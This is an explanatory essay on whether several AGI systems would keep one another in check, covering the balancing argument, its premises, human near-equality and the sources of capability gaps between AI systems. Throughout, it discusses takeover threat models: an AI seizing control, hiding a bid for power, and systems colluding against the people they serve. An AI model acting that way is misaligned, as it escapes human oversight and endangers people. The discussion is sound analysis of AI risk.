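# Would several AGI systems keep one another in check? Balance, capability gaps and collusion

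## What is the argument that several AI systems would keep one another in check?

Companies and governments are building AI systems that may one day do most intellectual work better than people, and some researchers fear that such a system could seize control of human affairs. Defenders of the balancing argument respond that the danger shrinks if several advanced AI systems exist, because each would stop the others from seizing power, much as rival politicians, firms and states check one another.

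The strongest version of the argument works even if none of the AI systems is benevolent. Suppose a dozen systems of similar ability have different owners and different goals, and one of them tries to take control of the world. Each of the other eleven has a reason to resist, since a system in full control could switch it off or take its computers. The eleven also have the easier task, because they need only block the attempt. *Possibilities and Implications of the Multi-AI Competition* (Wu, 2022), a student dissertation, points out that rivals can usually build up enough power to resist sooner than a leader can build up enough to dominate. A system clever enough to plan a takeover could foresee this resistance, and so would have little reason to try. The protection would last even as AI systems surpassed humans, because the systems keeping one another in check would all be improving.

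### The terms

An artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is an AI system that can do most intellectual work at least as well as skilled people. A superintelligence is far better than the best people at nearly all of that work. Either may be misaligned, meaning it pursues goals its developers and users did not intend.

In *The Polarity Problem*, the philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein ask whether one superintelligence will shape the future, which they call a unipolar outcome, or several will, which they call a multipolar one. More broadly, an outcome is unipolar if one AI system or its owner can overrule all others, and multipolar if several systems or owners hold comparable power. *Multipolar AI is Underrated* treats the two as ends of a spectrum, with a handful of nationalised AI projects in the middle. Wu adds that several systems make an outcome multipolar only if they have different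 goals and none can destroy or control another.

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom feared that the first project to reach superintelligence would gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to dominate all its rivals combined. He feared the project would use that lead to set up a "singleton", a world order with a single decision-maker at the top. The balancing argument is largely a reply to this scenario.

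### Who has made the argument

The idea is decades older than today's AI systems. An early blog post, Foresight Institute's *Mind Children*, credits it to the roboticist Hans Moravec, whose book of the same name appeared in 1988. In *Engines of Creation*, another book of the 1980s, the engineer Eric Drexler similarly suggested that AI systems can control one another, as institutions do. The idea later became part of the case for founding OpenAI. In December 2015 the journalist Steven Levy asked its founders whether sharing powerful AI with everyone would also arm a "Dr. Evil". Sam Altman replied, in an exchange quoted in Future of Life Institute's *Should AI Be Open?*, that "many, many AIs, will work to stop the occasional bad actors". He thought this far more likely than a single AI a billion times more powerful than anything else.

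Yann LeCun, a neural network pioneer who led AI research at Facebook at the time, first made his version of the argument in a post he marked as "not being really serious". Muehlhauser (2016) reproduces the post in *Reply to LeCun on AI safety*. LeCun proposed responding to a malevolent AGI by building a narrow AI whose only purpose is to destroy it. He argued that with equal computing resources the narrow AI would win, because it would use all of them for that one task, while the AGI would also need some to take over the world.

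Three years later, LeCun made the same point in a long public argument on Facebook, which *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* reproduces. The argument followed an article of 26 September 2019 that he wrote with the neuroscientist Tony Zador. *Don't Fear the Terminator* (LeCun, 2019) maintained that intelligence does not bring with it a drive to dominate. The computer scientist Stuart Russell objected that a robot whose only goal is to fetch coffee cannot fetch it once someone has switched it off, so it has a reason to disable anyone who might do so, even if it has no desire for power. LeCun replied that the robot's reason to protect itself lapses once the coffee arrives, that designers would build in safeguards and could add more later, and that any machine is open to physical attack. He also argued that a second machine, built solely to neutralise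 the dangerous one, "will win every time" if it has similar computing power, because specialised machines beat general ones. Zador proposed "protector robots", at least as well armed as the coffee robot. LeCun compared such defenders to a police force with jurisdiction over AI systems only.

Russell called the proposal "frankly terrifying". Yoshua Bengio, another pioneer of neural networks, took him to mean that the defenders would introduce new weapons and might be misaligned themselves. LeCun also suggested that powerful AI systems could set the objectives of other powerful AI systems, much as one neural network judges the output of another in some training methods. Bengio answered that such judges tend to be biased. LeCun thought the dispute was premature. The Next Web's *Why Facebook's AI guru isn't scared of killer robots* (2019) opens with his remark that, without even a hint of a design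 for autonomous AI, "we are arguing about the sex of angels".

In 2016 and 2019 he argued that the defending AI would win by specialising, but by February 2024, when he spoke to TIME, he argued that it would win by being smarter. Asked about a person who gives an AI system the goal of domination, he answered, in a passage reprinted in Perrigo's *Scrutinizing Meta's Top AI Scientist*, that it would be "my good AI against your bad AI", with smarter, good systems taking the bad ones down. Both claims need more support than he gave them. A chess program can specialise because the rules limit what its opponent may do. A defender against a general system cannot specialise in the same way, because it must be ready for hacking, fraud, persuasion and anything else the attacker might try. The claim that the good systems will be smarter assumes that the well-behaved side is ahead in capability.

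David Brin, an astrophysicist and novelist, argues in WIRED's *Give Every AI a Soul—or Else* (announced on his blog on 7 July 2023 in *Can dumb apes plan for future AI demigods?*) that only competition among elites in arenas with rules, such as courts, markets, science and elections, has ever curbed the powerful. He expects that people will soon be too slow to catch AI systems that cheat, so other AI systems must catch them. He wants these systems to be "separated individuals of relatively equal competitive strength", and proposes that every AI system above a certain level of ability keep a registered identity, which he calls a Soul Kernel, in one particular piece of hardware. Customers and rival systems could query it before doing business, and would refuse to deal with a system that had none. A system that exposed another's misdeeds would earn memory, processing power or access to physical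 resources. Brin (2024), in the magazine *Reason*, compares the arrangement to the way people already set lawyers on one another.

He does not claim to know that it will work, and he declines to say what the courts for such beings would look like. The older Foresight post also records an objection from the writer Michael Anissimov that an AI system might simply not care about an invitation to join society, since human sociability evolved over a long time. The post's answer is that membership would bring advantages so large that a rational system would have no other choice. This answer holds only as long as the system cannot get the same advantages by force.

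The fullest political version of the argument is in *Gaming the Future*, a book from the Foresight Institute, a non-profit organisation that funds work on emerging technologies. The book was drawing replies by July 2022. Its ninth chapter, *Welcome New Players*, describes civilisation as already a kind of superintelligence, one that coordinates many people and institutions without requiring them to agree on what is good. The chapter proposes admitting AI systems to this framework as new participants and relying on the joint activity of the others to constrain each one. Participants would then not need the right goals. For example, a system that wants more resources does no harm if it can obtain them only through voluntary exchange. The chapter states that each participant must be small compared with the rest. If one grows until the rest of the world is not much bigger than it is, the expectation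 that dealings will be voluntary can collapse.

The investor Albert Wenger argues that superintelligences would check one another without shared institutions. His blog post *A Dark Forest of ASIs* (Continuations, February 2025) opposes calls for a secret national project to build superintelligence first. He argues that the world avoided nuclear war through mutually assured destruction, which became possible only because spies passed the secrets of the bomb to Moscow and so created a second nuclear power. Many superintelligences would deter one another in the same way. Each would expect an attack if it reached for dominance, so each would stay "dark", meaning it would hold too few resources to attract notice. This would restrain even misaligned systems. He concedes in passing that they might instead join forces against humanity. He does not discuss another weakness in his argument, which is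 that a system that hides well can also prepare an attack unseen.

### Two human models

Brin and the Foresight Institute borrow from the separation of powers within a state. The Foresight chapter quotes James Madison, who argued in 1788, while defending the proposed US Constitution, that a government must be able to control the governed and must then be obliged to control itself. The Constitution divides authority among a legislature, a president and courts, and gives each of them means to obstruct the others. The Foresight chapter counts the resulting friction as a benefit. But the branches get their powers from a common set of rules, which were written to keep them comparable in strength, and voters outside the branches can remove many of the people in them.

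Wenger's model is the balance of power between states, where no authority stands above the parties. States arm themselves or form alliances against whichever of them threatens to dominate, and if their strength is comparable, no one planned it. Such a balance can preserve the great powers without doing much for anyone else. In the eighteenth century, Prussia, Austria and Russia kept the balance among themselves partly by dividing up Poland.

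For AI, an arrangement like Madison's requires people to set up the rules while they still can, and to make AI systems depend on them. A balance like the one between states doesn't need anyone to set it up, but it gives bystanders no rights. LeCun's police fit neither model, because a police force works by being stronger than any criminal. He is describing superior force on the right side.

### Five premises

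All these versions rest on the same five premises.

1. Several advanced AI systems exist. A single system would have no rival to stop it.
2. They are roughly equal. The capability gap between two systems is the difference in what they can do at the same moment, and if it is very wide, the weaker system's resistance makes no difference.
3. They stay roughly equal. A follower trails the leader by a lag, the calendar time it needs to reach the level the leader has now. In an intelligence explosion, meaning rapid, self-reinforcing progress in which AI systems improve AI systems, a lag of a few months could come to mean an enormous capability gap.
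4. They can detect and resist a rival's bid for power, and want to. The bid might stay hidden until it has succeeded. The offence-defence balance, or how costly it is to attack successfully compared with defending successfully, might favour the attacker. Or the systems might prefer collusion, acting together against the interests of the people they are meant to serve.
5. Their resistance protects people. Systems that block one another's ambitions might still push human beings aside, or harm them in the course of a fight.

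The argument needs all five premises. If ten AI systems were equal, stayed equal and watched one another without a lapse, but neither cared about people nor needed them, four of the premises would hold and people would still be in danger. Bayesian Investor's *Cooperation with and between AGI's* (2022), a reply to *Gaming the Future*, makes this point with an analogy: "Chimpanzees are not helped much by a better balance of power among humans." Someone who gives each premise an 80 per cent chance of being true, assuming the ones before it are, should give all five together about 33 per cent (0.8 multiplied by itself five times). If any premise fails, rivalry among the systems gives no assurance against an AI takeover, though good design or human control might still prevent one.

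The versions of the argument also differ in how close to equal the systems must be. Brin wants parity between individuals. The Foresight chapter allows for a leader that is stronger than any one rival, provided that the rest together far outweigh it. Wenger requires even less equality, because a much weaker party can deter a stronger one if it can do unacceptable damage in return. A moderate capability gap might therefore ruin Brin's scheme but leave Wenger's deterrence intact.

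### Developers, models and copies

"Several systems" can mean several developers, several models or several copies, and people often confuse these. A developer is a company, laboratory or government that trains AI systems. A model is one trained system, in practice a very large file of numbers that determines how the system responds. A copy is one running instance of a model, and a developer can run as many copies as its computers allow.

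Copies of the same model add the least to a balance among AGI systems. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein suppose that each new AGI has a ten per cent chance of sharing humanity's values. With twenty independently developed systems, the chance that at least one shares those values is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88 per cent. With twenty copies of a single model, the chance stays at ten per cent, because either all of them share those values or none does. Copies with opposing instructions can still argue against one another, but they share any flaws in the underlying model.

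Different models from one developer are a better check, but their shared owner can alter them all, and they usually have much of their training data and method in common. Models from rival developers at least have different owners. They may still share faults, since developers train on much of the same text and borrow one another's techniques. Bayesian Investor imagines people building a great many AI systems whose values approximate human ones, each with random mistakes. The mistakes would cancel out if they were unrelated, but Bayesian Investor calls it "wildly optimistic" to expect that.

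Brin asks how voting could work among entities that can divide and replicate at will. He proposes registered identities, which are meant to turn a swarm of copies into a limited number of accountable individuals. Registration does not make those individuals differ in character, though, and in *How Might Artificial Intelligence Come About?* Brin also asks for a diversity of "types, designs and minds". If ten companies licensed the same model, they would have separate interests, but their systems would all share one design.

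## Why do human beings manage to check one another, and how wide is the human range?

The balancing argument draws much of its appeal from human life, in which no person has ever subdued everyone else unaided. The English philosopher Thomas Hobbes gave the classic explanation in *Leviathan*, his 1651 book on why people need a state. Hobbes granted that some people are stronger or cleverer than others, but he held that the differences are too small to make anyone safe from the rest. Even the weakest person "has strength enough to kill the strongest", either through a secret plot or by joining forces with others in the same danger. He thought people were even more equal in mind, at least outside the sciences, because practical judgement comes from experience, which everyone gains at the same rate. As further proof, he observed that nearly everyone is content with their own share of wisdom,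 as people are when something is evenly divided.

### Why one person cannot overpower the rest

Hobbes's claim rests on some plain facts about human beings. A person has one body, which can be in only one place at a time and which a knife or poison can destroy. Human brains vary little in size. *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* (2017), an essay by the psychiatrist Scott Alexander on Slate Star Codex, cites a sample of 46 men whose brain volumes ranged from 1,050 to about 1,500 cubic centimetres, so the largest was less than one and a half times the size of the smallest. Everyone also has to sleep, and Hobbes pointed out that people lock their doors before they do, even in countries with laws and armed officers.

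People also cannot copy a skill from one head to another. A brilliant general can teach her recruits only slowly and in part, and whatever she has not taught dies with her. Anyone who wants to rule therefore needs guards, soldiers and officials. These people have their own interests and can desert, and the ruler is vulnerable to them while asleep.

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart argued in "Laws and Morals", a chapter of *The Concept of Law*, that no individual is so much more powerful than others that he can "dominate or subdue them for more than a short period" without cooperation. Hart called this approximate equality. He thought it was the main reason people accept rules that require everyone to hold back and compromise, since such rules are irksome but better than unrestrained fighting between near-equals. He also stressed that the facts behind these rules could have been different.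 If people had shells that made them almost immune to attack by one another, as some animals do, one obvious reason for the rule against killing would disappear.

People could still check someone they could not physically harm. In *The Minimum Content of Natural Law*, Skubik quotes a reply to Hart about tortoises. Other tortoises cannot kill or hurt a stubborn tortoise, but they can undo whatever it does or imprison it by standing around it in a circle. Skubik concludes that the vulnerability of a creature's interests matters more than that of its body. Others can obstruct anyone who wants to achieve something in a shared world. This gives them more ways to check a powerful rival, but the tortoises in the circle must still be strong enough to stop the stubborn one from pushing through.

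Hobbes thought that equality made people dangerous to one another. If two people are equally able, each has an equal hope of getting what both want, and so they become enemies. A farmer with good land must expect others to come "with forces united" to take it, so it is reasonable for him to master possible attackers first. Without a common power to frighten them all, people would live in a war of everyone against everyone, by which Hobbes meant a standing readiness to fight more than constant battle. Wenger's superintelligences, which deter one another with no authority above them, are in the situation that Hobbes thought unbearable for individuals. He thought it less miserable for kings, who permanently face one another with forts, guns and spies, because their subjects can still work in peace behind the frontier.

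Near-equality thus protects an ordinary person from a stronger neighbour in two ways. It allows a few people to stop any one person, and it gives everyone a reason to set up courts and police, which can then stop the strong much more easily.

### Two ways to measure the range of human minds

If people could check one another only because their minds are alike, it would matter how alike they are. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of superintelligence, believes they are far more alike than they suppose. His essay *My Childhood Role Model* (Read the Sequences, May 2008) contrasts two diagrams. The first is a line with the "village idiot" at one end and Einstein at the other, which is roughly how the scale of intelligence looks in daily life. On the second, a mouse, a chimpanzee, the village idiot and Einstein all sit near the left end, and the line runs far to the right, into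 the region of possible machines.

Yudkowsky argues from anatomy that the distance between Einstein and the village idiot is "tiny, in the space of brain designs". Both have a prefrontal cortex, a hippocampus and a cerebellum, with at most some minor genetic differences between them, and a chimpanzee could not tell them apart. He adds that evolution shaped the human brain for hunting and for arguing over shares of meat, and that people need their full concentration to multiply two three-digit numbers. A brain so badly suited to physics is unlikely to be near the limit of what is possible.

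When the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter saw the second diagram at a conference in 2006, he objected that Einstein should be "way off on the right". Yudkowsky was astonished, because he was thinking of computers the size of planets. He admitted that such examples come from science fiction and prove nothing, but his anatomical point does not depend on them.

If the human range is as tiny as the diagram shows, an AI system should cross it almost at once. Alexander illustrates this with a system that matches an average person on 1 January 2040 and Einstein the next day.

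AI Impacts, a research group that studies AI progress, has compared this prediction with the record by estimating how long machines took to get from the level of a human beginner to that of the best players. *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) puts the figure for chess at about 49 years. A 1957 program seems to have played like a beginner, and in 2006 a program called Rybka 1.2 earned a higher rating than any human had. Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, but winning one match does not establish that it was the stronger player overall.

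Go programs took more than 30 years to progress from beginner level to superhuman play. *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (Grace, 2020) estimates that programs were already better than human beginners by 1987, and dates superhuman play to 2017, when AlphaGo beat the top-ranked player, Ke Jie. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human range in English draughts* gives a period of about 38 years for draughts, from about 1956 to 1994. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human range in StarCraft* (2020) reports that programs took about 21 years to go from beginner to high professional level in that video game. Image classification is the exception. AI Impacts (2020) found that programs needed only three years to go from the level of an untrained person to that of a trained one on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs.

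People also differ widely when compared only with one another. AI Impacts' *The range of human intelligence* cites a 1957 study by the physicist William Shockley, who found that the top researchers in a laboratory were often at least ten times as productive as the least productive, who were also the most numerous. One year, in the Putnam competition, a mathematics contest for university students, a third of the entrants scored zero while someone scored 100.

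The machine records have weaknesses. Most of the well-documented cases are board games, and the chess ratings from the 1950s come from graphs whose sources AI Impacts could not find. *AI Performance on Human Tasks*, a project that set out to extend the method, found that researchers often test programs only against experts, so there is no record of when the programs reached a beginner's level. Years are also an awkward measure of distance, since the number of years depends on how fast computers improved and how many people worked on the problem. Progress within the range could also be very uneven. Alexander notes that as late as September 2015, no program had beaten a professional at Go in a fair game. By March 2016, AlphaGo had beaten Lee Sedol, who had won 18 world titles, by four games to one.

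Even so, Yudkowsky's diagram was a poor guide to timing in these games. He has since conceded that he underestimated how long AI would take to get from the apparent level of a village idiot to that of Einstein, though he still considers that time a small fraction of the field's 75-year history.

### Can both be right?

AI Impacts' *Making or breaking a thinking machine* argues that similar brains need not perform similarly. The group's study of the human range gives a genetic reason. Every generation brings new harmful mutations, and natural selection removes them only gradually. If many of them impair thinking, people will differ in ability however hard the human brain is to improve. Breaking a random part can ruin a machine, but adding a random part won't necessarily improve it. In the extreme case, a brain-dead person may have almost the same brain structure as a healthy one, but nobody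 would conclude that an AI system at the brain-dead person's level is about to reach the healthy person's.

This explanation weakens the arguments on both sides. Yudkowsky cannot infer from people's similar anatomy that the engineering path is short, and AI Impacts accepts that wide variation among people is weak evidence of how hard it is to build a cleverer machine. The number of years in its studies is stronger evidence than the variation, because it measures how long the engineering took.

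Slate Star Codex considers the more radical answer that the human range is enormous, even compared with the gap between people and other animals. Brain volume offers slight support. In the sample of 46 men, the largest and smallest brains differed by 450 cubic centimetres. Chimpanzee brains measure 275 to 500 cubic centimetres, which is 550 to 775 less than the smallest human brain in the sample. The human spread is therefore more than half the gap between that brain and a chimpanzee's. However, Alexander calls volume a very weak proxy for intelligence, and he finds his own conclusion hard to believe.

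He also suggests that "human level" is an average of unlike things. A self-driving car may have faster reflexes than any driver but cope badly with ice, so its overall record could stay within the human range for years. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, a philosophy paper of February 2026, goes further and opposes placing minds on a single line. It treats general intelligence as the ability to achieve many kinds of goals in many kinds of environments. On that view, neither of Yudkowsky's diagrams could be corrected. A system could be far ahead of a rival in one respect and behind in another, and the outcome of a struggle would depend on which abilities it called for.

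### What a gap does in a contest

For the purpose of checking a rival, resemblance between two brains matters less than what happens when their owners compete. Chess has an exact measure of this, the Elo rating, named after the physicist Arpad Elo. If the stronger player's rating is *d* points higher than the weaker player's, the stronger player's expected score per game is

E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)),

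where a win counts as 1 and a draw as one half. Equal players each expect 0.5. With a gap of 400 points, the power of ten comes to 0.1, and E is 1/1.1, or about 0.91. With a gap of 750 points, E is about 0.99. Each further 400 points multiplies the odds in the stronger player's favour by ten.

The ratings that AI Impacts collected for its chess study rise in nearly even steps. Magnus Carlsen's 2,882 was the highest human rating on record at the time, and the engine's rating was the highest on the Swedish Chess Computer Association's list in July 2020.

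| Player | Rating | Lead over the row above | Expected score against the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beginner | 800 | | |
| Average player | 1,500 | 700 | 0.98 |
| Professional level | 2,200 | 700 | 0.98 |
| Carlsen at his peak, May 2014 | 2,882 | 682 | 0.98 |
| Best chess engine, July 2020 | 3,558 | 676 | 0.98 |

The gap between Carlsen and the engine is less certain than the others, because people and engines earn their ratings in separate pools, and a rating predicts results only against players in the same pool. If we treat the two ratings as comparable, the engine is about as far above Carlsen as Carlsen was above a player of professional level. That lead is a third of the gap between a beginner and Carlsen, yet Carlsen could expect only about two points from a hundred games against the engine.

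A wide human range does not protect people against a rival slightly above its upper end. AI Impacts' evidence suggests that machines may spend years within the range of human ability, which gives people time to notice and prepare, but it does not suggest that a machine must be vastly better than the best human to win nearly every game. The gap between two contestants matters more here than how large that gap looks on a scale that includes mice.

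Chess also shows why large differences in skill among people have not led to domination. By the formula, a beginner could expect to take one point from Carlsen in about 160,000 games, though nobody has tested the formula anywhere near that range. Yet Carlsen has no power over the beginner, who can refuse to play. The rules of chess also prevent the weaker side from bringing friends or attacking at night, the remedies Hobbes had in mind. Outside the game, people can use those remedies, and many kinds of effort add up. If one of Shockley's best researchers did ten times the work of a colleague, eleven such colleagues together would still do more. Adding people helps much less where a task depends on one excellent idea or move, as in chess, and a struggle that consisted mainly of such tasks would favour the cleverest side even against great numbers.

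People have managed to check one another despite wide differences in skill, because even the most gifted person has one body, limited waking hours and a need for allies. We can infer little from this about how a being with superior skill and none of those limits would fare.

### Groups are much less equal than people

Groups escape several of the limits of individuals. An army can be in many places at once and post sentries while the rest sleep. A state can train successors and pass on its weapons and methods for centuries, so it can accumulate advantages that one person cannot. An AI system that runs as thousands of copies is in this respect closer to a state than to a person.

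Hart, as Skubik recounts, pointed to modern states as a case of extreme inequality in power, which makes relations between them very unequal. He thought international law was still possible, but with a different structure from law within a country. Weaker states can survive beside stronger ones, but they cannot count on the approximate equality that protects citizens from one another.

The philosopher David Hume described the extreme case in an eighteenth-century thought experiment, which Skubik quotes. Hume imagined rational creatures who live among human beings but are so much weaker in body and mind that they can never resist, or make anyone feel their resentment. He concluded that there would be "absolute command" on one side and "servile obedience" on the other, and that this would not amount to society, which requires some degree of equality. He added that their great superiority in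 power had tempted Europeans to regard the Indians in this way, and that they had thrown off the restraints of justice in dealing with them. The two peoples had the same kind of brain and the same need for sleep, but their societies differed enough in weapons, organisation and resistance to disease for one to conquer the other, sometimes with very small forces.

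## What could make two AI systems differ more than two people do?

People can differ only so much, because each has one body, a brain of roughly standard size and perhaps sixteen waking hours a day. Developers choose the corresponding quantities for an AI system, and they can change some of them a thousandfold. In the discussion of his essay *AGIs as collectives*, Richard Ngo (2020) remarked that variation in human intelligence already has a huge effect, and he presumed that variation among AGI systems will be much bigger. Whether he is right depends on how AI systems can vary and how much each kind of variation affects their ability.

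### Differences that come from training

Training compute is the amount of calculation a developer uses to adjust a model's numbers until it performs well. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), a set of measurements from a research organisation that tracks the industry, training compute for leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, or roughly 10,000-fold in all. People differ far less in brain size and in how much time they have to learn as children.

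But most of that range lies between models from different years, and rivals in the same year are much closer. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much computing capacity five leading developers used in December 2025, in units of one Nvidia H100, a common AI chip. OpenAI used the most, about 1.74 million, which was 2.8 times as much as SpaceXAI, which used the least, about 0.62 million. These totals cover research and serving customers as well as training. The gap is wider outside this group. Epoch AI reported in November 2026 that Huawei's AI data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has about 7 per cent of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

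A developer with better training methods can get more from the same chips. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a 2024 study which found that such improvements cut the compute needed for a given performance by a factor of two to six each year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) looks for later models that matched earlier ones with less training compute, and finds that the compute needed fell by a factor of 2 to 400 a year, with a median of about 10. The paper calls this method quite unreliable because it has so few data. No one has found a way to speed up human training this much, such as by training a surgeon in a tenth of the usual time.

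A better method may also help a developer more if it has more chips. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) reports experiments in which a decade's improvements made small models only about eight times as efficient, but it estimates a total gain of about 3,360-fold when larger scales are taken into account. Most of that gain came from replacing an older network design, the LSTM, with the Transformer, the design behind today's language models. If later discoveries follow the same pattern, having more chips will increase the lead a developer gets from better methods.

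Developers can also redesign a system or retrain it for a new purpose, whereas a person can study harder but cannot redesign their own brain. In September 2024 OpenAI introduced the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Since then the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests, has risen by 14 points a year. Epoch AI estimates that models without this feature have improved by 6 points a year.

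### Differences that appear when a system runs

Aguirre (2025) forecasts in *Keep the Future Human* that superintelligent systems could operate hundreds of times faster than people. At a hundred times human speed, a system would do a year's worth of human thinking in under four days, and people differ from one another far less than that in how fast they think.

Current AI systems already differ in speed. In September 2026 Epoch AI measured how long systems take to begin answering a question about a long text. The wait grew with the square of the text's length for two versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.6, and almost in proportion to the length for two of Anthropic's Claude 5 models. If these patterns hold, making a text ten times as long would make the wait about a hundred times as long for the GPT models and about ten times as long for the Claude models.

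The owner of a system can also make it more capable after training by spending more compute on each answer, so that it can reason for longer or try several approaches and compare them. Epoch AI reported in September 2026 that the price of AI was falling thirteenfold a year. At that rate, a fixed budget buys thirteen times as much reasoning about a question as it did a year earlier. A person can also spend longer on a hard problem, but cannot do a month's thinking in a day.

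Inequality between AI systems most resembles inequality between people when it comes from tools and private information. A lawyer with access to a client's files will usually beat an equally able lawyer without it. A system that can run programs, search a company's records or operate laboratory equipment can do things an identical system without such access cannot. Large developers also see more of how people use their products. OpenAI serves around one billion users, and their requests can show the company where its systems fail.

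Unlike a person, a model can have millions of copies. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* compared the number of tokens, or word fragments, that OpenAI's computers could process in a day with the number that a human worker gets through by reading, thinking and writing. It estimated that GPT-5 could supply the equivalent of about 7 million workers, counting only tasks the model could already do. By October 2026, Epoch AI thought that the computing capacity under construction could support more AI agents than the United States has workers.

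These figures measure capacity and give little indication of whether the workers are any good. In November 2026 Epoch AI gave six models real tasks from its own office, and none met the standard Epoch would expect of an employee. The six included Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the two highest-scoring models on Epoch's index.

Copies of a model can also acquire a skill together. As a commenter on *We are headed into an extreme compute overhang* points out, a developer that fine-tunes a model (adjusts it with a little further training) can install the change in every copy at once. A hospital that hires a brilliant surgeon can't copy that surgeon's skill to its other surgeons. Acquiring the skill in the first place is still difficult, though. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes results from a test built around a complex board game, which suggest that AI systems struggle to learn from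 experience.

### What thirty times as many copies can do

Suppose two developers have equally good models. The smaller developer has 1,000 units of compute for running its model, and each copy needs one unit, so it can run 1,000 copies. The larger developer has 10,000 units and software that is three times as efficient, so it can run 30,000 copies, thirty times as many.

A tenfold gap in compute is wider than any gap among the five leading developers at the end of 2025, but narrower than the gap between Colossus 2 and Huawei's site. A threefold gap in efficiency is less unusual. If prices fall thirteenfold a year, a threefold gap equals about five months of progress, although better chips account for some of the fall.

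When work can be split into separate pieces, thirty times as many workers get about thirty times as much done. They can search thirty times as much software for security holes, or hold thirty times as many conversations. They can also make more attempts at a hard problem: if each independent attempt has a 2 per cent chance of success, thirty attempts have a 45 per cent chance of at least one success (1 − 0.98³⁰).

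Copies of one model, however, are far from independent, because they share its flaws. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (2026), the economist Phil Trammell suggests that one Einstein working with Niels Bohr might have made faster progress in quantum mechanics than a hundred Einsteins. A large workforce also has to avoid duplicating work, and some experiments cannot start until others have finished. But new copies can start with everything the existing ones know, without years of education, and can exchange notes and results. Trammell therefore expects automation to bring a large but limited one-time increase in how many researchers can usefully work together.

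Ngo calls a group of cooperating AI systems a "collective AGI", and he thinks such a group could be far more capable than any of its members. He argues that humans became a problem for chimpanzees because millions of people built on one another's knowledge, not because any single human was clever enough.

Adding members to a group is still a poor substitute for making each member more capable. *AGIs as collectives* also claims that a person with a brain twice as large would be much more intelligent than two ordinary people working together, because the parts of a single brain fit together more efficiently. A group can reorganise itself more easily than a brain can, but Ngo expects a group to be harder to retrain for a new goal, since developers may not be able to tell which members were responsible for a joint result.

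Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, finds it implausible that any number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Standard economic models of research imply that a large enough group would.

Tadepalli's own model treats research as many different tasks, all of them necessary. Let *L* be the number of human researchers, *X* the amount of AI labour, measured as an equivalent number of researchers, and *a* the share of tasks that AI systems can do at all. As long as *a* is no larger than X/(L + X), research output is

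R = [a^(1/σ) · X^((σ−1)/σ) + (1 − a)^(1/σ) · L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1)).

Here σ measures how easily extra effort on one task makes up for too little effort on another, and Tadepalli sets it at 0.61. Suppose AI systems can do half the tasks. If AI labour equals human labour, research output is twice what the humans would produce alone. Running thirty times as many AI copies then raises output by a factor of only 2.5, to five times the human level. Even an unlimited number of copies could not raise output above about six times the human level, because people would still have to do the other half of the tasks.

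If the systems can do 90 per cent of the tasks, the same thirtyfold increase in AI labour raises output from 2 to about 28 times the human level. Extra copies therefore raise output much more for a developer whose model can do more kinds of work. The formula leaves out the compute that researchers need for their experiments, so the real gains could be smaller in both cases.

### The objection from scaling laws

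A sceptic can accept all these differences and still expect AI systems to be nearly equal in ability, because ability has grown much more slowly than the resources used to produce it.

The best-known evidence comes from scaling laws, which are formulas fitted to experiments that relate a model's error to the resources spent on training it. For language models the usual measure of error is the loss, which is higher the worse a model predicts the next word of a text. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI published *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, in which they found that loss falls as a small power of the compute *C*, provided that developers choose the size of the model well:

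loss ∝ C^(−0.05).

Ten times the compute cuts the loss by only about 11 per cent (a factor of 10^(−0.05), or about 0.89). Halving the loss would take about a million times the compute. By the same formula, the 2.8-fold gap between OpenAI and SpaceXAI would make their losses differ by about 5 per cent, even if both companies used all their chips for training.

A later scaling law predicts a steeper fall in loss as compute grows, but only for part of the loss. It comes from a 2022 study by Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind, which found that developers had been making their models too large for the amount of text they trained them on. The formula includes a floor that no amount of compute can remove, since nobody can predict every word of a text. Each tenfold increase in compute cuts the loss above the floor by about 30 per cent. But a large model is already close to the floor, so a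 tenfold increase would have cut the total loss of the study's main model by only about 4 per cent.

The philosopher David Thorstad extends the objection beyond language models. According to *Summary: Against the Singularity Hypothesis*, he argues that exponential growth in computing power has brought only linear gains in chess, Go, protein folding, weather forecasting and the prediction of oil reserves. The Epoch Capabilities Index fits this pattern: it has risen by a steady number of points a year while training compute has grown fivefold each year.

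If Thorstad is right, a developer with ten times its rival's resources might have a system that is only slightly better. The balancing argument could then hold even if the owners of AI systems had very unequal resources.

### How a small improvement can decide a long task

The usual reply is that a small change in loss can greatly change what a system gets done. Many valuable tasks take many steps, and one uncorrected mistake can ruin the whole task. Suppose a task has 500 steps. A system that gets each step right 99 per cent of the time has a 0.99⁵⁰⁰ chance of completing it, which is under 1 per cent. For a system that gets each step right 99.9 per cent of the time, the chance is 0.999⁵⁰⁰, or about 61 per cent. The two systems would score almost the same on a test of single steps.

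The same arithmetic helps to explain how useful work can grow exponentially while test scores rise steadily. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, measures the length of task that a system completes in half of its attempts, where length is the time a skilled person would need. Tadepalli reports that this length has doubled every four to seven months for the leading systems, or grown between threefold and eightfold a year. Thorstad complains that his opponents have offered no measure of performance that improves exponentially. METR's measure may be one, although it covers only software and research tasks.

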